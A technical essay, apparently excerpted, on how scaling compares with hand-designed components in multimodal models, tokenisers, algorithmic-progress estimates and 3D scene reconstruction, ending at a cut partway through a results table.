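For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, the broadest study of models that read both images and text, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models. They compared a single network with a chain of two. In the first design, one transformer receives words and raw image patches. In the second, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors and passes them to a separate language model. In the main comparison, they trained both designs from scratch on images and text together.

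At equal compute C, the single network and the design with a separate encoder performed almost identically. Their losses fell in proportion to C^(−0.0492) and C^(−0.0494) respectively, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11% in both. The single network did slightly better at small sizes and needed fewer parameters for the same result, so it takes fewer resources to run.

Most developers, however, start by joining a language model and an encoder that someone has already trained. Shukor and colleagues tested this approach in two smaller experiments. In the first, they compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens of text. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with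 pictures.

In the second experiment, both designs started from the trained language model, and the two-part design also received a trained vision encoder. With longer training, the single network could catch up on text and mixed documents, but closing the gap on captions was harder. It needed much longer still when the comparison included the encoder's earlier training. Assembled models seem to owe their lead mostly to this earlier training, and much less to their division into parts. Reusing trained parts is still a good reason for a developer with a limited budget to assemble a model.

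Text and images may also need different amounts of data as models grow. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), a study of models that generate both, found that the best number of training tokens grew with training compute C in proportion to C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for images. At these rates, the ratio of image data to text data should be 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion. A sparse network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, reduced this mismatch. Even without sparsity, one model did about as well as separate text and image models at equal compute.

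Other studies find different balances between model size and data. Shukor and colleagues put the data exponent for captions at 0.48, but their models output only text, so their loss measures how well a model writes about pictures, not how well it draws them. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), it is best to grow model and data about equally for both text and vision, while audio gains more from extra parameters than from extra tokens. That study also found that text and vision interfere with each other, whereas *Beyond Language Modeling* traces most such interference to avoidable choices of data and architecture. An average over all types of data can hide these differences. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) notes that Shukor's study modelled a single aggregate loss, although it also fitted each type of data separately.

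### Why one curve cannot settle a contest

A smoothly falling error curve shows that a method improves with scale, but whether it will beat another method also depends on the other method's curve.

Imagine a pipeline with designed stages and a general model trained end to end, with these errors at compute C, in arbitrary units:

pipeline error = 0.08 + 0.5 × C^(−0.3)

general-model error = 0.03 + C^(−0.2)

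| Compute | Pipeline | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.143 | 0.281 |
| 10⁶ | 0.088 | 0.093 |
| 10⁷ | 0.084 | 0.070 |

At a thousand units, the general model makes about twice as many errors as the pipeline, and its designers might reasonably give up. The two are nearly level at a million units, and the general model becomes more accurate at about 1.7 million. The pipeline has the larger exponent, so its avoidable error shrinks faster, but it still loses because its error floor is higher. One of its stages may discard information that later stages cannot recover.

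The floor is also the hardest part to measure. Suppose researchers have tested the general model only between 10⁴ and 10⁵ units. A different curve, with a floor of 0.09, can match the true one at both ends of that range and differ from it by only about 2% in between. With that floor, the general model would never overtake the pipeline. A little measurement noise is therefore enough to hide whether the general model will ever overtake the pipeline.

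*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that received images through a pre-trained vision encoder of about 400 million parameters with models that received raw patches. Both used the same data and the same range of language-model sizes. The two performed almost identically on plain text, but the models without an encoder did worse on text about images throughout the tested range. At the largest budget, 10²¹ operations, they needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

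The loss of the models without an encoder fell faster, though, with an exponent of 0.378 against 0.300. The fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, six times the largest budget tested. Recent flagship models use around 10²⁵, so if the forecast is right, the encoder stops being an advantage well below their scale. The crossing comes earliest for science questions, where the pictures are mostly text, symbols and simple diagrams. It comes much later for captions, reading text in images and computer screens, which depend on fine visual detail.

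The forecast assumes that both designs have the same error floor. Chen and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor would have the same leftover error either way, since both kinds of model see the same examples. That is true, but it doesn't show that both designs can approach perfection. As they acknowledge, six points over a tenfold range of compute can't identify separate floors. When they fitted the curves to smaller budgets and predicted the largest, the predictions were off by 0.01% for one design and 2.2% for the other. The second error is about as large as the one that hid the crossing in the invented example. The vision encoder also stayed the same size while the language models grew, so a larger encoder might have kept its lead longer.

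### Curves outside their range

Short extrapolations often work well. Shukor and colleagues fitted their formula to models with up to about 4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of models with 8 billion to within 0.6% on average.

Long extrapolations are much less certain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's curve. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest measured compute. Depending on the set, reaching the same loss took between 14 and 146 times as much compute on the most pessimistic curve as on the most optimistic one. Some of this spread comes from imperfect searches for the best fit, but a better search does not remove the problem, since on artificial data two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed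 by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of good fits instead of a single line.

The shape of the formula also matters. Hoffmann's version adds the penalty for a small model to the penalty for little data. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the two interact, as they did in Kaplan's. On one large collection of runs, the two formulas were about equally accurate far outside the fitted range when they were fitted to all the training points. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid of model and data sizes, the error of Hoffmann's formula was six times as large.

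A third weakness is the way researchers estimate the best model size for each compute budget. In a popular method, they train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to the losses and take the size at its lowest point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that this method is systematically wrong when the true curve is lopsided, as it is when model size and data have quite different exponents. *Beyond Language Modeling* and Chen and colleagues both used this method, though Chen and colleagues also tried a second one, which gave similar exponents.

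Too little tuning can hide a scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried different numbers of hyperparameter settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. No law was visible with 4 or 16 settings per size, but one appeared with 64 and became accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. At 134 million parameters, 28% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 8% at 4 million.

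This is a particular problem when comparing designs. If a team tunes its own method more thoroughly than the rival's, the small-scale results will unfairly favor its method, and curves fitted to those results will give biased predictions for larger scales.

### From loss to task performance

People want correct answers, accurate outlines or good translations from a model, and these don't always improve in step with its loss.

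One reason is that many tasks require several steps, and errors compound as they do along a pipeline. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten independent steps correctly only 35% of the time, but at 95% per step it completes them 60% of the time. So a modest, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump, and a task that every model fails may show no progress for a long time.

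*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, even after suitable transformation. Seemingly harmless changes in the experimental setting could change the trend completely. Researchers have since tried more flexible formulas and intermediate measures, such as the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), task performance remains hard to predict reliably.

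In vision, a lower loss can bring little improvement on tests. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, gave models the same total amount of text and captioned images but changed when the images first appeared. For a model with 1 billion parameters, introducing them late instead of from the start lowered the loss on captions from 0.966 to 0.903, but scores on two tests of questions about pictures rose by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The delay also made the model worse at text, which lowered its scores on text tests. Liew and colleagues suggest that answering a question about a picture takes both vision and language, so improving one at the other's expense may achieve little. Scores on picture questions did rise when a larger model lowered its losses on both captions and text.

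Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have about equal abilities if they learned from the same data, even if their architectures differ. This supports using loss in controlled comparisons such as Chen's, but most of the comparisons between general and specialist models in vision and translation involved different data.

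Comparing an end-to-end model with a traditional pipeline is even harder, because a pipeline often has no overall loss to plot. In speech translation, for example, the speech recogniser and the translation model each have their own training error, and neither measures the quality of the final translation. Researchers have to compare the complete systems by their task scores, which are the hardest results to extrapolate.

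### Why power laws appear

There is no agreed explanation for the regularity of these curves. The most common one looks to the data. As *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recounts, word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and a great many are rare, and natural images contain power laws too. Suppose that the k-th most common pattern in the data appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s), and that a model learns the common patterns first. Once it has learned n of them, the error from the rest is roughly proportional to

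Σ over k > n of 1/k^(1+s) ≈ 1/(s × n^s)

The error then falls as a power of the number of patterns learned, and the exponent s comes from the data.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues made this kind of explanation testable in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. They used only these two measurements to predict how fast loss falls with more data, and the predictions closely matched experiments on two text datasets.

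Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) offer another explanation, based on the network, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They start from the idea that a model stores many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Geometry makes the average interference inversely proportional to the model's width, whether or not the features' frequencies follow a power law. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so the loss from interference should shrink as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.34 and 0.35 in the two fits for language models. Both explanations could be right, because Cagnetta's result concerns the data term and this one concerns the size term.

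The two explanations have different consequences for human design. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that, within a broad class of models, changes in architecture or data change a scaling law's coefficients but not its exponents. If so, a design that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss would halve it at every scale. A helpful hand-designed stage would keep its proportional advantage indefinitely, and a general model could overtake it only if the general model's loss levelled off at a lower value.

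When the encoder's own compute is left out, Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, with exponents of 0.378 without an encoder and 0.300 with one. Including that compute raises the second exponent to 0.362, so the two are nearly equal. They expect the difference to reappear in larger models, where the encoder accounts for less of the total compute, but they have not yet trained models large enough to check.

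## How much of the gain came from scale, and how much from human design?

A scaling law describes how one design's performance changes as it grows, but people had to choose the design first. *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's reply to Sutton in March 2019, six days after Sutton's essay appeared, argued that the essay left out most of that human work. Image labelling was the leading example of learning's success, yet it depended on convolution, which people had designed so that a network could recognize an object wherever it appeared in an image. Brooks expected that a network without this built in would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn it.

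Brooks argues that when designers leave something out, they need more data to make up for it. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light, but cameras record very different values for the same red, and one network trained for driving misread a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. Engineers could collect and label enough images to teach the network about colour, but Brooks counts that as building knowledge in, just as much as programming a colour-correction stage. He would judge a method by everything it requires, including the human ingenuity that goes into networks and data sets.

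Six years later, Brooks extended the argument to speech and language in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A typical speech recogniser samples the sound about 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies, cuts the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. The use of convolution in neural networks goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive tokens, which are mostly words and parts of words. People make these design choices before learning starts, so they still choose the inputs and outputs of an end-to-end system. Brooks concludes that robots won't learn to use their hands from video alone, because nobody has built a comparable front end for touch.

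He is clearly right that the front ends were there, but that doesn't show the systems needed them. Researchers can test this by removing a front end and measuring how performance changes.

### Images and sound without the front end

Convolution was the first hand-designed component to go. The Vision Transformer, which did without it, needed far more images than a convolutional network before it pulled ahead, but Brooks was wrong to forecast that it would also take more computation. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" reported that the model matched the accuracy of the convolutional networks it was compared with, using a quarter to half of their pre-training compute. Some human design remained, since the model still cut every image into a regular grid of squares.

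Dropping convolution did little to improve accuracy. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. Their best network classified 90.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, about the same as Vision Transformers trained with similar compute. The transformer's advantage is that one network can process words and image patches together.

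Speech models have mostly kept the hand-designed front end. Tara Sainath and colleagues at Google trained a recogniser on raw sound waves in 2015. With over 2,000 hours of speech, it matched one trained on frequency bands, and combining both inputs cut errors by only 3%. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 (2020) also learned from the raw wave, but people sized its seven convolutional layers so that each output covered 25 milliseconds, the old frame length. Even Whisper, with all its training audio, uses 80 hand-picked frequency bands. The bands are quick to compute and discard little that a listener would miss, so a learned replacement can't improve on them much.

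### Tokenisers

In text, researchers have worked hardest to remove the front end. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe language models as trained almost entirely end to end, with tokenisation as the exception. (Brooks also lists embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens, but ordinary language models learn these along with everything else.)

Tokenisers usually use byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, which have 256 possible values. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols in a large collection of text, merges them into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In English, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", which then merges with "e" to make "the". Llama 3's tokeniser has 128,000 tokens, which average 4.57 bytes each on English text (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni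 and colleagues, 2026, *Compute Optimal Tokenization*).

Developers fix the model's vocabulary of tokens before training, so errors in the model's output can't be used to correct it. The model receives "strawberry" as one or two tokens and has to learn the spelling indirectly. Vocabularies built mostly from English split other languages into more tokens, so text in those languages takes more computation to process. A standard model also uses the same amount of computation on every token, however predictable.

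Feeding in plain bytes solves some of this but makes the sequence more than four times as long, which hurts performance. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) reports that, at equal compute, a plain transformer reading bytes averaged 44.1% on seven language tests, while one with a tokeniser averaged 53.3%.

### Byte patches and learned chunks

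Pagnoni and colleagues' Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT, groups bytes into patches of varying length. A small network turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes the vectors, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. The cost depends mainly on how often the large transformer runs, so BLT tries to run it where prediction is hard. A separate small language model estimates the uncertainty about each next byte:

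H = −Σ over bytes v of p(v) × log₂ p(v)

A new patch starts where H exceeds a threshold. Suppose the text is a question about who composed *The Magic Flute*, and the small model gives each of four possible first letters a probability of 1/4. Then H is 2 bits. After "Moz", the probability of "a" might be 0.99, which lowers H to about 0.08 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, the large transformer runs before the "M", and the small network predicts most of the remaining letters.

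With up to 8 billion parameters, BLT performed as well as Llama 3's design when trained with the same compute. It could also run with up to 50% less compute in exchange for small losses in quality. But BLT replaced the tokenizer with another front end, a separately trained model that places the boundaries, so errors in BLT's output can't change where the boundaries go.

Hwang and colleagues' H-Net learns the boundaries together with everything else. For each byte it computes two vectors, q and k, and compares the current q with the previous k:

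p = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity of q and the previous k)

If the two vectors point in similar directions, p is near 0 and the chunk continues. If p reaches 0.5, a new chunk begins. A yes-or-no cut blocks the training signal, just as a written transcript does between a speech recogniser and a translator. H-Net avoids this by blending an uncertain chunk with the one before it in proportion to p, so the output changes smoothly with p. An extra error term keeps the average chunk near a length that people choose.

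The team gave every design the same text and nearly the same compute. The scores are averages over the seven tests:

| Design | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a tokeniser | 53.3 | 55.5 |
| Bytes, cut at spaces by a fixed rule | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| Bytes, learned chunks | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Bytes, learned chunks grouped into larger learned chunks | 55.5 | 58.2 |

H-Net beat the tokenised model, but so did a model that simply cut the text at spaces. In the larger models, cutting at spaces also did better than learning a single level of chunks, though the space-based model had more parameters for the same compute. Much of the gain over tokens therefore seems to come from the layered network that people designed around the chunks. Learning the boundaries helps more clearly when the network does it at two levels, or when the text has no helpful spaces. On a Chinese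 test, H-Net scored 66.3 and the tokenised model 59.9.

### Why tokenisers are still here

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bolmo* that every leading language model still used tokens, although several papers had claimed better results from bytes. They blamed the way researchers test the alternatives. A new byte model is usually trained from scratch and compared with a token model also trained from scratch, while the best token models keep improving through better data and later training. Few teams have the resources to repeat all that work. Minixhofer and colleagues instead converted a finished token model with 7 billion parameters into a byte model, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. The converted model was much better with individual characters and stayed competitive on standard tests.

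The 2026 results are mixed. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) returned to an ordinary transformer without BLT's separate parts. With equal parameter counts, its byte models predicted text better than token models, but with equal training compute the token models did better at every budget tested. The byte models' clearest advantage was in tasks that depend on fine detail. With 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.9% on word manipulation, compared with 80.8% for the token model. On a test of reading text in images, the byte model scored 42.4% and the token model 34.7%.

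Wang and colleagues also found that the byte model forms word-like units on its own. When it copied a string with all the spaces removed, its middle layers drew mostly on the positions where words ended. The team could then run 7 of its 28 layers on averaged groups of about four bytes with little loss. As with BERT and grammar, the network had learned something close to the stage that engineers used to build by hand. Much of its advantage over a token model of equal size came from doing more computation, since a token model that ran its layers four times closed most of the gap.

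Smaller byte models show no general advantage either. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared byte and token inputs in models with 350 million parameters. The byte model was better at manipulating characters, while the token model was better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests. They tied on the other tasks.

Even the usual measure for these comparisons is suspect. Researchers divide a model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text, on the theory that this treats all tokenisers alike. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested the theory on models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over all tokens. For these,

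bits per byte = log₂(vocabulary size) / average bytes per token

A byte-level model that guesses uniformly scores log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. A model that also guesses uniformly but uses Llama 3's tokeniser appears far better, at about 3.7 (17 bits per token divided by 4.57 bytes per token). Bits per byte is also a poor predictor of trained models' test scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined one network trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers, and bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on each of four tests. H-Net's test scores are therefore better evidence than its lower loss.

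Some evidence suggests that cheaper computation will favour finer units. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 BLT models with different average patch lengths, and the best length became shorter as the training budget grew. Compressing the input into longer patches saves computation, which matters less to a developer who has plenty of it.

Without a tokeniser, the input would still reflect human choices. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that byte models only move the design work elsewhere. People designed UTF-8, the code that represents text as bytes, mainly for the Latin alphabet, so an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi or Chinese character usually takes three.

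### Knowledge that enters through the data

Brooks complains that human work has only moved into the data, and Anna Rogers makes a similar complaint. She separates a "soft" reading of the bitter lesson, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. She doubts that many language researchers believe the hard reading, and she objects to the soft one.

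Sutton's argument covers knowledge that researchers build into their systems, but not knowledge they put into the training examples, which Rogers calls a loophole. Developers now select text by checking which samples raise the score on chosen benchmarks. Rogers compares this to early programs for which people wrote hundreds of patterns, except that they now supply hundreds of examples of each pattern. Developers can't tell which of the rarer patterns a model has missed. Rogers argues that text written by another model doesn't help, because that model also learned from people.

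This applies better to facts, customs and usage than to mathematics or programming. Those subjects are closer to chess, because a proof checker or a test suite can grade answers that no person wrote, though someone still has to build the exercises.

Developers spend a great deal on such material. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the simulated tasks on which models practise. These totals cover much more than examples written by experts. For that part of the spending, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* as saying that "billions of dollars" go to doctors, scientists and other specialists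 who write questions, answers and reasoning. Millidge likens this to the era of expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists.

Worked examples differ from the rules in an expert system, which applied each rule as written and could not improve it with more computation. A network fits examples along with everything else it has seen, can combine them in ways the people who wrote them didn't foresee, and may learn more from the same examples when it is larger. Sutton had two practical objections to built-in knowledge, that it takes people's time and that it complicates the method, and only the first applies to examples. The soft reading therefore holds if it concerns a system's structure, which is what Sutton was writing about. The hard reading doesn't, because doctors still have to be paid to supply the examples.

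### Dividing the credit

Several groups have estimated how much better methods contributed, usually by measuring how much compute they save. A method that matches an older one with a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold gain. In vision, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. In language, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for roughly 60% of the combined growth and better methods for 40%.

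Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain and at first could not. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Most reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, an older recurrent network, with transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

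The missing gains appeared when the team compared designs at several sizes. As they raised the target from a poor loss to a better one, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29. This happens whenever two power laws have different exponents. If avoidable loss falls as C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−β) for the new one, then

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, for instance, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain from the same invention four times as large. Extrapolating Gundlach's curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, still short of 22,000.

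If this is right, the 60–40 split is misleading, because scale and design multiply each other's effects. The transformer would have looked like a modest improvement without the growth in compute, and that compute would have produced much smaller gains without the transformer. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger sparse transformers appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

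However, the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the curves extrapolate some five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. A small error in one exponent would greatly change the figure of 352. LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have tuned transformers far more thoroughly over the years.

Other evidence on whether a design can change the slope is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 speech study in which Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs, and two other studies in which architecture hardly affected the slope. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures over a wide range of sizes and found that the best one at a small size was often not the best at a large one. The ordinary transformer scaled most reliably, though other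 architectures beat it at some sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared early and modern transformers, they found almost no difference in slope. So most design work seems to shift the curve without changing its slope.

### The argument over data

In 2026 the debate turned to data as a third source of progress. Epoch AI suggested that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, an argument it credits to Millidge. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training models with combinations of seven model recipes and seven public text collections, using one recipe and one collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newest collection cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent.

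Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Their models were tiny, and many inventions of the period were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small runs can't show. Careful filtering probably helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. They also scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice in English, which favour collections of well-written English web pages. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than about 3, based on other researchers' comparison of data sets.

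Tom Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the share of progress due to scale depends on how often people measure progress. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests them at the old budget instead, the gain might be 2.5-fold. Growth in compute therefore inflates year-by-year estimates only a little, but it can account for most of the measured gain over a decade-old LSTM. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real figures.

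### What scale replaced and what it made more valuable

Most of the designs that scale has displaced threw information away. Pronunciation dictionaries, parse trees and SIFT descriptors force the input into categories that people chose. Learned models have made these designs largely unnecessary where data are plentiful.

Front ends that only rearrange the input have lasted much better. Tokenising text and cutting a picture into squares are both reversible, so they lose no information. Splitting audio into frequency bands loses some, but little that matters for recognising words. These designs save computation but slightly reduce accuracy, so they should become less valuable as computation gets cheaper. The tokeniser looks the most likely to be replaced, though a system like H-Net uses a more elaborate network in place of a simple list of tokens.

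Scale has raised the value of designs that help a model use more compute. An improvement that halves the cost of training saves $500 on a $1,000 run and $50 million on a $100 million run, even if it doesn't change how quickly performance improves with compute. An invention that also speeds up that improvement, as the transformer seems to have done, has a further advantage that grows with the budget. Choosing and writing training data has become more valuable too, judging by what developers pay for it. It is less certain how much filtering helps the largest models, because they can train on a good deal of poor text without harm.

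## Where do hand-designed stages still win?

Hand-designed stages still give the most precise results in structure-from-motion, the task of reconstructing camera positions and the shape of a scene from a set of photographs. They are also still used in document reading, where their lead over end-to-end models has almost disappeared, and in video compression, where learned systems produce smaller files but need far more computation.

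### The classical way to rebuild a scene

A classical system such as COLMAP, the most widely used one, works in five steps:

1. It finds keypoints, which are small distinctive spots such as the corner of a window, and describes each one, usually with SIFT.
2. It compares the descriptions to find keypoints in different photographs that show the same physical spot.
3. For each pair of photographs, it works out how the camera turned and in which direction it moved, and discards matches that don't fit.
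4. It combines these pairwise results into one set of camera positions, and locates each keypoint in space where the lines of sight from different cameras meet.
5. It refines all the cameras and points together, a step called bundle adjustment.

You can't tell how far the camera moved from two photographs alone, because a perfect doll's house photographed from close up looks the same as a real house photographed from further away. The system gets a consistent scale only from points that appear in at least three photographs. COLMAP adds photographs one at a time, while GLOMAP, a newer related system, places them all at once, which is usually faster.

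Bundle adjustment looks for the cameras and points that minimise

Σ over sightings of ρ(distance between the observed pixel and the predicted pixel)

The function ρ limits the influence of bad matches. The prediction comes from camera geometry. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a point lies 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right. It should appear 1,000 × 2/10 = 200 pixels right of the centre. If the current estimate puts the point 2.01 metres to the right, the prediction is 201 pixels. A one-centimetre mistake at ten metres therefore produces a one-pixel error, or about 0.06°, which the system can correct.

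### One network instead of the chain

DUSt3R, which Shuzhe Wang and colleagues published in 2024, takes two photographs and outputs a 3D position for every pixel. Larger sets of photographs still needed a separate step to align the pairs. VGGT (2025) removed that step. Its network takes one to hundreds of photographs and produces camera parameters, depth maps and 3D points in under a second. VGGT treats one photograph as the reference for all the others, while its successor π³ uses no reference. These networks rely on what they learned from many other scenes instead of solving equations about the scene in the photographs.

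Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys (2026), in *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction*, compared the two approaches and combined them in a hybrid called GLUEMAP. For every pair of photographs, they took the larger of the errors in rotation and in direction of movement, and scored each system with

AUC@X = 100 × average over pairs of max(0, 1 − error/X)

At X = 1°, a pair with a 0.2° error scores 0.8, and a pair with an error of 1° or more scores zero. A small X tests precision, while a large X mostly tests whether the system got the layout roughly right.

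| Test | Classical (GLOMAP with SIFT) | π³ | π³ with bundle adjustment | GLUEMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH3D, precisely measured scenes (AUC@1) | 45.6 | 13.2 | 30.6 | 53.0 |
| CO3Dv2, single objects (AUC@10) | 49.9 | 76.6 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| IMC2021, landmarks, 5 photographs (AUC@3) | 39.6 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| IMC2021, full collections (AUC@3) | 76.9 | 35.2 | 45.8 | 73.0 |
| LaMAR, thousands of photographs (AUC@10) | 12.4 | out of memory | out of memory | 59.1 |

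The three researchers helped build COLMAP or GLOMAP, so they had a stake in both the classical system and the hybrid. But other groups have since found the same pattern on ETH3D.

### Why more photographs help one and hurt the other

The π³ network wins on CO3Dv2 because many objects have plain surfaces and the photographs overlap little, so the classical system finds too few matches to calculate from. π³ was trained on many similar objects and can infer the shape of a chair's far side. With 40 photographs of each object instead of 10, the classical system led by 50.0 to 47.1 at the stricter 3° threshold, although π³ stayed ahead at 10°.

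The landmark photographs in IMC2021 come from the internet and differ greatly in light and viewpoint, so five of them may share hardly any keypoints. In a full collection, two photographs that don't match directly often both match a third. Each spot on the landmark also appears in many photographs, so measurement errors partly cancel out.

π³ compares every photograph with every other. Five photographs make 10 pairs and 25 make 300, and in a large scene most pairs show different places. Pan and colleagues think the network struggles to separate the relevant pairs from the rest. To test this, they measured how many steps from one overlapping photograph to the next it takes to reach the furthest part of a scene from its best-connected photograph. The accuracy of all three networks they tested fell as this number rose. Taking more photographs of the same stretch did not help the networks, and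 two of them did better with fewer.

Lookalike places make this worse. In a set of indoor scenes with several similar rooms, π³ tended to merge different rooms into one. GLUEMAP first uses another network to remove image pairs that look alike but show different places. On one part of this set, GLUEMAP's score before bundle adjustment was 70.2 with the filter and 13.6 without it.

After filtering, GLUEMAP runs π³ on groups of one photograph and at most 25 neighbours. Classical methods then join the groups, and bundle adjustment refines the result. On ETH3D, bundle adjustment raised the score at 1° from 20.3 to 53.0, so most of the precision comes from this last classical stage. Pan and colleagues also added artificial matches based on the network's depth estimates. These were essential where photographs barely overlapped, but they slightly lowered precision on ETH3D, where ordinary SIFT matches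 alone scored 55.8.

### Have larger networks closed the gap?

In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Oxford and Meta built a much larger successor to VGGT. They trained versions with up to 10 billion parameters on about 4 million labelled scenes and videos, more than 15 times as many as VGGT had. In shorter runs, increasing the training sequences from about 2,000 to 2 million cut the error in 3D points from 0.275 to 0.073, or roughly 36% for each tenfold increase.

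On ETH3D, with ten random photographs per scene, VGGT scored 18.8 at 3° and π³ scored 35.3. VGGT-Ω scored 51.5 with 1 billion parameters and 56.3 with 10 billion. Wang's team did not include COLMAP or GLOMAP or report results at 1°. Their results can still be roughly compared with Pan's, because π³ scored almost the same in both tests (35.3 and 36.1). In Pan's test, the classical system scored 62.2 at 3° and the hybrid, GLUEMAP, scored 76.9. VGGT-Ω has therefore probably closed most of the gap between π³ and the classical system at 3°, but it remains well behind GLUEMAP.

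Part of this progress depends on the classical pipeline. To label 800,000 of the training videos, Wang's team matched keypoints with SIFT and newer methods, ran COLMAP's bundle adjustment and discarded doubtful results. Training on these labels passes COLMAP's precision on to the network.

Later tests on ETH3D still show a wide gap at the strictest threshold, though they don't include VGGT-Ω. Aung, Kocur and colleagues (2026), in *DGSfM*, didn't give any system the cameras' focal lengths. Weber, de Mayo and colleagues (2026), in *InitFree-SfM*, gave the focal lengths to the classical systems but not to the networks, which partly explains why their gap is larger.

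| Comparison (AUC@1 on ETH3D) | Best result from COLMAP or GLOMAP | Best single-pass network | The team's own hybrid |
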